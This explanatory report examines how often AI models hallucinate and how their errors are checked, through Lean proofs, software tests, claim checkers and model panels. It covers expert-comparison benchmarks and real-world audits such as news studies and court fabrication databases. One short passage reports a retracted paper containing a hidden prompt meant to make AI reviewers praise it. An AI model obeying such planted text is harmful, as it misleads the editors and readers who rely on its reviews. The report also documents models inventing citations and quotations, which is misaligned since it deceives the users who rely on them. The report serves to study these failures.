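### What an accepted proof leaves unchecked

Lean checks a proof of the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Any statement about every whole number that is both above 5 and below 5 is true, because no such numbers exist. A mistranslated condition can make a hard problem trivial in the same way, and Lean will accept the proof.

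People therefore have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is far less work than reading the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a new result about the Riemann zeta function whose paper is 199 pages long, but whose formal statement is nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

The explanation that accompanies a formal proof can also be wrong. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes giving GPT-6 Astra a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asking it to translate the proof into Lean. The false proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model instead wrote a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A reader could mistake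 this for confirmation of the original argument.

The same paper found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. At one point the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen expects the Lean code to contain a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

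### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that "many of the proofs" have Lean versions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some unformalized results could contain issues.

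Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third. At 42%, a system that released only results whose proofs Lean had accepted would have published about 156 and held back 216. Leech and colleagues add that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while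 Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure is not an error rate, because mathematicians had read only a small part of the release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

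Errors may also spread from one manuscript to another. A proof concerning Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has solutions, depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three arguments were independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that the final result is fully proved would be only 86%.

Checking the rest by hand is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture was still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

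Formalizing every result first would have delayed the release, but perhaps not by much. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that finding a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took 17 more. The extra time may be harder to justify for everyday questions, most of which cannot be written in Lean.

### Software tests and calculators

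Programmers usually check code by running it on selected inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. Tests take little effort and catch many hallucinations, including calls to functions that don't exist, if a test runs the line containing the call. But they can't guarantee correct results for inputs that nobody tried. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 but gives the wrong answer for 2100.

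A program can rarely be tested on every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second. Tests can also contain the same mistake as the program. If the same model writes the program and the tests, both may omit the rule that 2100 is not a leap year.

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean and had AI systems prove that it met a mathematical specification. The Lean kernel checked each proof, so it would reject an incorrect proof from an AI system. The translation and the specification still have to be correct.

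Calculators and database queries remove a narrower class of error. A calculator will multiply 15 mg per kilogram by 70 kg correctly every time. But if the model enters the patient's weight in pounds (154), the calculator will do the arithmetic correctly and still return 2,310 mg, more than twice the correct dose of 1,050 mg.

### Checking prose claim by claim

Ordinary prose cannot be checked mechanically like a formal proof, but a system can split a draft into claims, search for evidence on each one, and delete or correct those it cannot support. A language model has to decide whether a source supports a claim, so the verifier can hallucinate too.

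The 2025 labelling system of Obeso and colleagues, which caught 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items, gives an idea of how well this works. In the formula, that makes *a* 0.84 and *b* 0.19. Suppose a draft contains 100 such items, 10 of them wrong, and the system deletes everything it flags:

| | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Right items | 90 | 76 |
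| Wrong items | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong share | 10% | 2.5% |

Like conformal filtering, this check removes some correct items. Here it removed 14, along with about four fifths of the errors. A better verifier could correct claims instead of deleting them, but each correction is a new claim that may also be wrong.

The newer HalluHard pipeline may do better, but its 88% agreement with human graders on content does not show how many of the disagreements were missed errors and how many were false alarms. Longer answers also take more checking. A report with 200 claims needs at least 200 judgements, many of which require reading a long document.

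A verifier that searches for evidence may not be independent of the generator either. If the generator took a falsehood from a web page, as chatbots did with the invented disease bixonimania, the verifier may find the same page and accept the claim.

### Panels of models

Another option is to ask several models and release an answer only when they agree. Suppose three models each get 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of the questions and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so about 1.5% of the released answers are wrong. The models disagree on the remaining 48% of the questions, so the system doesn't answer them.

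If each model still errs 20% of the time, but half of its errors come from a misconception all three share, the panel releases answers to 73% of the questions, and 14% of those answers are wrong. The panel costs three times as much as one model, and a fourth similar model would probably make most of the remaining errors too.

The answer-twice experiment by Kalai and colleagues tests an extreme case, a panel made up of one model. Comparing the results with and without the check gives rough values for *a* and *b*.

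| Model checking itself | *a* | *b* | Wrong share of given answers before | Wrong share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.32 | 28% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 45% | 37% |

When Claude Opus 4.5 checked its own answers, it accepted two thirds of the wrong ones, so the check helped little and more than doubled the work. Models from different developers should share fewer errors, but they learn from much of the same web text.

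A second model can be very useful when given a specific question. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches between one lemma of the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version, and it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. A general verdict means little unless one also knows how often the model rejects correct proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October results, at least one of which it labelled "a serious hallucination".

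Text can also manipulate a model that reads it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a since-retracted biomechanics paper that contained a hidden prompt meant to get AI reviewers to praise it. Every model on a panel would read the same prompt, so adding models would not necessarily help.

### Fields without a cheap check

Much of what experts do has no quick and reliable test. A system that released only answers a program could verify would have to abstain on many questions that a doctor or lawyer answers well.

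| Field | What a program can check cheaply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a formal proof is valid | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Programming | Whether code passes its tests or meets a formal specification | Whether the tests or specification cover what the user needs |
| Tax | The arithmetic | Whether the right rule applies |
| Law | Whether a case exists and contains a quotation | Whether a court would accept the argument |
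| Medicine | Whether a dose is within the usual range | What is wrong with the patient |
| Forecasting | Whether the probabilities add up to 100% | Whether they are any good |

A diagnosis may need a scan, a biopsy or months of follow-up to confirm, and some patients recover without anyone learning what they had. Two good lawyers can read the same cases and disagree about what a court will decide, and most legal disputes settle before a judge rules on them.

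Forecasts can be checked eventually, but not before a user has to act on them, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was sound. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Judging the model takes many forecasts, and the developer may have replaced it by the time the outcomes are known.

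## Comparisons with human experts

When a program can't easily check an answer, researchers compare the model with human experts. They give both the same exam, have a judge compare their work without knowing who produced it, or grade the work against criteria that experts wrote. Only some of these tests measure fabrication, so a model can reach expert level on several and still make things up.

### Exams with an expert baseline

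GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts who could use the web score 34%. Models have passed both scores. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the hardest questions, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), which introduced the test, reports that the experts' score rises from 65% to 74% if one disregards clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. About nine of the 35 points they lost were therefore slips by people who knew the material. The test is multiple-choice, so it gives a model no opportunity to invent a reference and no credit for abstaining.

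The experts had not seen the questions before, but a model may have been trained on them. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, an older academic exam, and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. When they reworded 100 questions to describe their subjects indirectly, average accuracy across six models fell by 7 points overall and by almost 20 points in law.

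These results deserve limited weight. Each subject had only about 17 reworded questions, and GPT-4o wrote the new versions, some of which may be harder than the originals. DeepSeek-R1 got just 29% of the original questions right, close to random guessing, so something probably went wrong in running or grading it. The models are also old.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is designed to avoid leaked and easy questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote it, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors tried their questions on leading models and could submit only the ones the models failed. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and reviewers with graduate degrees helped cut them to 2,500.

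Unlike GPQA, on which human experts scored 65%, HLE has no measured human score. Its contributors wrote questions in their own specialities, so the exam in effect compares one model with all of them together. A single professor would probably answer most of its questions incorrectly. Early model scores were low partly because a filter had removed questions that models could already answer.

The exam requires a confidence with every answer. To calculate calibration error, the researchers square each gap between confidence and accuracy, average the squares and take the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than a plain average would. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 30% of them right, then gives 50 at 40% confidence and gets 20% right. The gaps are 60 and 20 points, so the calibration error is about 45, compared with a plain average of 40.

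| Model | Accuracy on HLE | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 points |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 points |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 points |

GPT-5 could have brought its calibration error close to zero by stating 25% confidence on every question, without getting any more of them right. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and the exam's creators expected later models to improve quickly.

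Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions. Models still give a confidence score, but the main result is the share of correct answers, which rewards guessing.

### Blind comparison of finished work

Most professionals are paid to produce documents, drawings and spreadsheets, not to answer exam questions. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, along with the work they had produced. A model did the same task, and another expert in the occupation then chose the better piece of work without knowing which was the model's.

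Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied just under half of its comparisons with human experts. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83%.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which a panel of three language models does the judging. It turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one contestant is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of wins is

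1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set the human rating at 1,000 and rated Claude Fable 5 at 1,818, Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,638 and GPT-5.5 at 1,531. Under the standard Elo formula, Fable 5 would beat the human work about 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 95% of the time.

These figures measure how often model judges prefer a model's work, and those judges may favor its style more than a human expert would. The current version of the test also sets its scale relative to a DeepSeek model instead of human performance, so new ratings no longer directly measure a model's lead over people.

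Human experts can prefer a model's work to a person's even when the model makes serious errors more often. Suppose an accountant makes a serious mistake in 1 report out of 100 and a model in 3, but the model's other 97 reports are clearer and more thorough. A judge who spots every mistake could still prefer the model's report about 97% of the time. A judge who misses some of the mistakes would prefer it even more often.

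Patwardhan and colleagues partly addressed this by asking experts how bad the losing work was. The experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

### Marking schemes written by experts

A marking scheme can penalise specific errors that would not show up if graders only chose which reply they preferred overall. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) uses criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds points for something a good reply should contain or subtracts them for something harmful or wrong. A reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

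A hypothetical scoring scheme for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtracts 8 for a made-up drug dose. A reply that does all three gets 7 out of 15 points, or 47%. A shorter reply that only advises emergency care gets 67%. If the scheme subtracted only 4 points for the made-up dose, the first reply would score higher, at 73%. The physicians who set the points therefore decide how much useful content can compensate for a fabrication.

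OpenAI's o3 scored 60% on HealthBench when the benchmark was released in May 2025, and GPT-5 scored 67% three months later. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored lower than the leading models. When Arora and colleagues gave physicians replies from the newest models to edit, the edited versions were no better on average than the originals.

HealthBench grades replies against many criteria, which favours replies that cover everything, and doctors seldom write at that length in a chat window. Artificial Analysis now adjusts HealthBench scores for length. The grader is a language model, GPT-4.1, so some of its errors affect the scores.

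An average over thousands of replies can hide a few dangerous ones. Arora and colleagues therefore also scored the worst of 16 replies to each question, which lowered o3's score by about a third. A patient usually reads only one reply and cannot tell whether it is one of the worst.

### A legal test that gives no credit for hallucinated work

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in 2026. In an example from Harvey, a partner needs a memorandum on the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The model must search deal documents for change-of-control clauses, which can let the other party end a contract when a company is sold. It must then assess the risk and advise the board.

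LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reports that this task has 57 marking criteria, covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents. A memorandum must meet all 57 to pass, because one that overlooks a serious risk could mislead the buyer however good the rest is.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. It published the first results in July in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks. Of the 28 models tested, 13 did not fully pass any task.

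That version had no separate check for hallucinations, so a memorandum could meet every criterion and also contain an invented fact. Harvey's studies with lawyers found that hallucinations were a main reason for preferring one thorough document over another. Version 1.1 therefore added a check:

1. A language model compares the finished work with the documents supplied for the task. It lists statements that contradict them, attribute to them something they don't contain, or make specific claims about the matter with no basis in the record.
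2. A second pass re-examines each item and upholds or dismisses it.
3. It classes a hallucination as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and as minor otherwise.
4. One material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

If the work is not eliminated, its score is the share of three model judges that found every criterion met. The table gives some results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, as of early December 2026.

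| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the top 15, but ranked tenth. It missed about two criteria per task, out of a median of 55, and added between one and two material hallucinations. OpenAI's Astra for Law missed about three criteria per task but rarely made anything up, which makes it the better choice even though it met fewer criteria.

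The rule's effect on scores is hard to isolate, because Artificial Analysis changed the tasks and the judges at the same time. Anthropic's best score fell by about half, from 14.2% for Fable 5 in July to 7.2% for Fable 5.2. But the share of criteria met, which the rule does not affect, also fell, from 93.6% to 91.0%. Harder tasks, stricter judges or differences between the two models must therefore account for some of the drop in the best score.

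The number of hallucinations limits how much the rule could have lowered each model's score. Astra for Law had 0.03 per task, or about four in 120 tasks. The rule could have made it fail at most four tasks for hallucinating, which would have lowered its score by 3.3 points, so it would have scored no more than about 24% without the rule. Muse Spark had about 200 hallucinations, enough to make it fail every task. If they were spread at random, only about 19% of its tasks would have had none, so the rule probably lowered its score far more than those of OpenAI's models.

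Omissions are the main obstacle for the leading model. If it met each criterion independently 94.4% of the time, it would meet all 55 in about 4% of tasks. Its actual score is higher because its misses cluster in some tasks. To pass 95% of tasks, again assuming independence, it would have to meet 99.9% of the criteria.

The check doesn't cover citations to cases and statutes or test whether the legal reasoning is right. A memorandum could therefore pass even if it cited a non-existent case, an error for which courts have sanctioned lawyers.

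The checker is also an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol. Every OpenAI model in the top 15 has a rate below 0.1, while the lowest rate for another company's model is 0.36. If GPT-6 Sol overlooks errors that related models tend to make, the real gap is smaller. Artificial Analysis found little favouritism among the judges that apply the criteria, but spotting hallucinations is a different task.

The test also scores models on Harvey's criteria without comparing their work to a lawyer's attempt at the same task. A good lawyer might miss one criterion in 55 too, so a score of 20.8% does not mean that the model is a fifth as good as a lawyer.

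### Experts and models on the same cases

LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a study in which Vals AI, an evaluation company, gave seven kinds of task to four commercial AI tools and a control group of lawyers. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* says the lawyers came from the legal services company Cognia Law.

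As a group, the AI tools did better than the lawyers at document analysis, information retrieval and data extraction, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*. The lawyers did better at redlining (marking proposed changes in a contract). The study did not compare the lawyers with lawyers who used the tools.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do realistic legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. The researchers graded the work and checked it for hallucinations. Students using o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but introduced more hallucinations. Those using Vincent AI introduced about as many as students without AI.

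With o1-preview, quality and fabrication rose together. However, the participants were students, and an experienced lawyer might have caught more of the invented material. The study also did not test either tool working alone.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, and also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

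The score combined correct decisions, omissions and mistakes, so it does not separately count each group's inventions. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The design is still useful for testing whether a doctor and a model correct each other's errors. In this study, a doctor working with the model did not do measurably better than the model alone.

A written case leaves out much of a doctor's work, because somebody has already examined the patient, chosen which symptoms to record and ordered tests. A model that reasons well from the written case may do worse when a patient forgets to mention a symptom and nobody asks about it.

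### How often experts are wrong

Experts often misreport their sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked whether cited papers supported what medical articles said about them. About 17% of the quotations were inaccurate, and about half of those errors were serious.

In HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with search failed on 29% of its cited claims in medicine. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for published medical authors, because HalluHard's questions are deliberately hard and its marking is strict. The two figures still suggest that the gap between a late-2025 model and a published medical author is a matter of degree, as experts are also far from error-free on this task.

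Doctors also miss diagnoses. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, estimated that about 5% of American adults who see a doctor outside hospital experience a diagnostic error each year. They judged that about half of these errors could cause harm.

Specialists sometimes disagree on the right answer. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore and colleagues (2015) had 115 pathologists examine slides that a panel of three experts had already classified. The pathologists agreed with the panel 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

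This makes expert level hard to define for such cases. A model that agreed with the panel 80% of the time would outscore the average pathologist, but some of its "errors" might be reasonable readings, and it might sometimes be marked correct for repeating the panel's mistake. Wrong answer keys cause the same problem in factual tests, but in these cases more checking may not settle which answer is right.

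### Why the number of errors is not enough

Suppose a doctor makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, of which 2 are severe, and a model makes 30, of which 6 are severe. The model makes 40% fewer errors, but if a severe error does more than six times as much harm as a mild one, the doctor does less harm overall. If it does twenty times as much, the doctor's errors do as much harm as 88 mild errors, and the model's do as much as 144.

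Some kinds of error are easier to catch than others. A researcher who misquotes a paper has usually seen it, and the mistake is often an exaggeration or a detail carried over from another study. A model can also invent the paper, its authors and its findings. An editor can detect an invented paper with a quick search, but a search won't reveal an omission. A partner can notice that a memorandum ignores a change-of-control clause only if they know the clause exists.

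Experts can be badly overconfident, but a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order another test, ask a colleague, or tell others what needs checking. GPT-5 had a 50-point calibration error on HLE, so its stated confidence gave users little help in deciding which answers to check on the questions that were hardest for it.

Errors by a widely used model are also less independent than errors by many experts. One doctor's mistaken belief about a drug affects that doctor's patients, and a second doctor may correct it. A model can repeat the same mistake to millions of people, and a second opinion from that model may confirm it. A model and a group of experts can therefore have the same average error rate, but with the model there is a much higher risk that a single mistake will harm many people.

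### Where models match experts

Leading models now beat specialists on closed questions in science. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm some of their work without any comparison with people. In law, they matched or beat the Vals control group at finding and extracting information from documents. GDPval suggests they also do many self-contained office tasks at least as well as professionals, according to human judges. In medicine, the evidence for parity is strongest for written cases and health questions in a chat.

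The evidence is weaker for work that requires examining a patient, questioning a client or deciding which facts to collect, because these tests supply most of the relevant facts at the start. In such work, an expert often has to discover that a fact is missing.

Severe errors still separate models from careful experts in law and medicine, because one severe error can outweigh many small improvements. Astra for Law's rate of 0.03 material hallucinations per document is among the lowest in the Harvey test, but a firm that produced 1,000 such documents would still have about 30 to find. The test did not measure how many a team of lawyers would make, so it cannot establish whether 30 is more or fewer than the firm has now.

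## Records of errors in real use

Tests that compare AI with experts use tasks that somebody chose and prepared. In ordinary use, people ask whatever they like, often using a free chatbot, and usually have no answer key. Evidence on the accuracy of those answers comes from outside audits, from developers who can sample real conversations, and from errors that caused enough trouble for someone to record them.

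### The same questions every day

For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to the Turkish news site TRT Haber. One answer per question from each chatbot per day would total about 7,700 answers. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff annotated the answers by hand and scored them for factuality, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

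The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. One of their most common weaknesses was presenting old information as current. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although the government had raised it to £9.95 in June 2025. Several chatbots also presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied throughout the UK.

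Gemini made one of its errors by calculating a figure that official statistics gave correctly. On 4 August, when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals of 1 August.

Daily repetition reveals errors that a single test would probably miss. Several models were asked each day when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they gave the correct answer, 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others they gave 2022. If a chatbot is wrong one day in seven, a single test has an 86% chance of recording it as right. Seventy daily tests would almost certainly catch the error, but one user in seven would still get the wrong answer.

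The study asked too few questions to supply an overall error rate, even with repetition. Seventy answers about asylum support give very little information about how a chatbot handles tenancy law. The choice of questions also affects the result. In a separate analysis that Full Fact (2026) had published in August, several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, in some cases even after Full Fact had published a correction.

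### Answers about the news

The largest audit of news answers was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

That figure includes missing context and opinion presented as fact, so it is not a hallucination rate. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. The 20% figure is closer to what this report calls hallucination. The newsletter Popular Information adds that 12% of the direct quotations were inaccurate and some were invented.

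Gemini had sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, which accounted for much of the overall sourcing problem. The other three assistants averaged about 17%, assuming each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers.

The study followed an earlier one by the BBC, which found significant issues in 51% of answers, according to Tech.co's *Study*. The drop from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of progress, since the later study covered many more broadcasters and languages. Models have continued to name former prime ministers as current ones. ChatGPT did this with Rishi Sunak in the BBC's study, and DeepSeek made a similar error about his successor two years later.

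A more recent audit used more questions but less human judgement. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the start-up Forum AI put over 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and used its own model to grade the answers. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and almost 52% of Grok's did. Anthropic responded that it would welcome a chance to review the data. Forum AI also reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, readers who judge answers by their references will trust the less accurate answers.

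Chatbots seem to do better against deliberate propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025, and reported in the headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". A chatbot that rejects a false story fact-checkers have already debunked can still miss a little-publicized change in a benefit rate.

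The sources a chatbot can reach also limit its answers. Stanford HAI, a research institute, audited six chatbots on current stories from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages, so a chatbot that complies with this will cite the original report less often, however good its search is.

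Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a test in which the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, gave more than 22,000 prompts to models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o and compared their answers with official government sources. Many answers were correct, but quality varied, especially on less common queries. The chatbots also rarely said that they did not know, a problem that the news audits mostly do not examine.

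### What developers measure

Developers can measure errors on the questions their users really ask, which outside auditors cannot sample. OpenAI gives a model prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations, and a second model with web access picks out the factual claims in each answer and checks them. In its system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety and reliability, OpenAI found that this grader agreed with people on 75% of the claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more of the real errors than people did.

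AIgazine, a news site, relays the results that OpenAI published with GPT-5.2:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. The share of answers with a major error was a third lower for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, but only a fifth lower than for GPT-5. Even the best of these models made a major error in roughly one answer in 17. These rates are far below those in HalluHard, which uses deliberately difficult questions.

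The figures published with GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October 2026, are much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* calls it "a significant step up on factuality and coding". Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives error rates on an internal set of prompts that tend to induce errors. In the table below, the earlier model's rate at maximum effort is calculated from the reported drop of 18 points.

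| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | about 22% | 4.3% |

OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so both models make errors less often than this in normal use. The comparison still suggests a large improvement between two models of the same class. GPT-6.1 Terra also erred almost four times as often at low effort, where answers are faster and cheaper, as at maximum effort.

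The way a developer collects hard prompts can exaggerate progress, as with the difficulty filter in AA-Omniscience. Suppose two models are equally good, and each gets a random 10% of prompts wrong. On a set made up only of the first model's failures, the first model gets every prompt wrong and the second gets 10% wrong. The same caution applies to the user-flagged cases in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also leave out errors that users did not notice.

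Outsiders can't repeat any of these measurements, because the prompts are private. A developer's figures are therefore more useful for comparing its own models on the same prompts than for ranking them against a competitor's models.

### Invented citations in court

Courts produce unusually good records of fabrication, because a lawyer's opponent has a reason to look up every case cited and the judge may describe the result in a public decision. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, typically a citation to a case that does not exist. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions, and does not try to track every false citation.

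The number of cases has grown quickly:

- The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries, and said that Charlotin had added over 30 in May 2025 alone.
- On 4 June 2026 the count was 1,545, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).
- By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company.

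The last two counts imply about 150 new entries a month, roughly five times the number in May 2025. The United States accounts for 68% of the total. Countries differ in how much they litigate, how many decisions they publish and how easily Charlotin can find them, so this share does not show that American lawyers are more careless.

Courts have begun to respond with rules as well as penalties. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amended court rule that requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

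### Invented references in reports and papers

Fabrications also get through professional review. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would refund part of its fee for a government report on the welfare system, produced under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report cited nonexistent academic works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service.

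Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors. The first one he noticed was a book he had never heard of, credited to a colleague and on a subject outside her field. A reader who did not know the colleague would have had no reason to doubt it.

Fabricated references in scientific papers have also increased since 2023, according to Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University and was quoted by UA.News. This seems to conflict with the retest by Queen and Zou, in which the newest models rarely invented references. Topaz attributes the increase to more researchers using language models, not all of them the newest.

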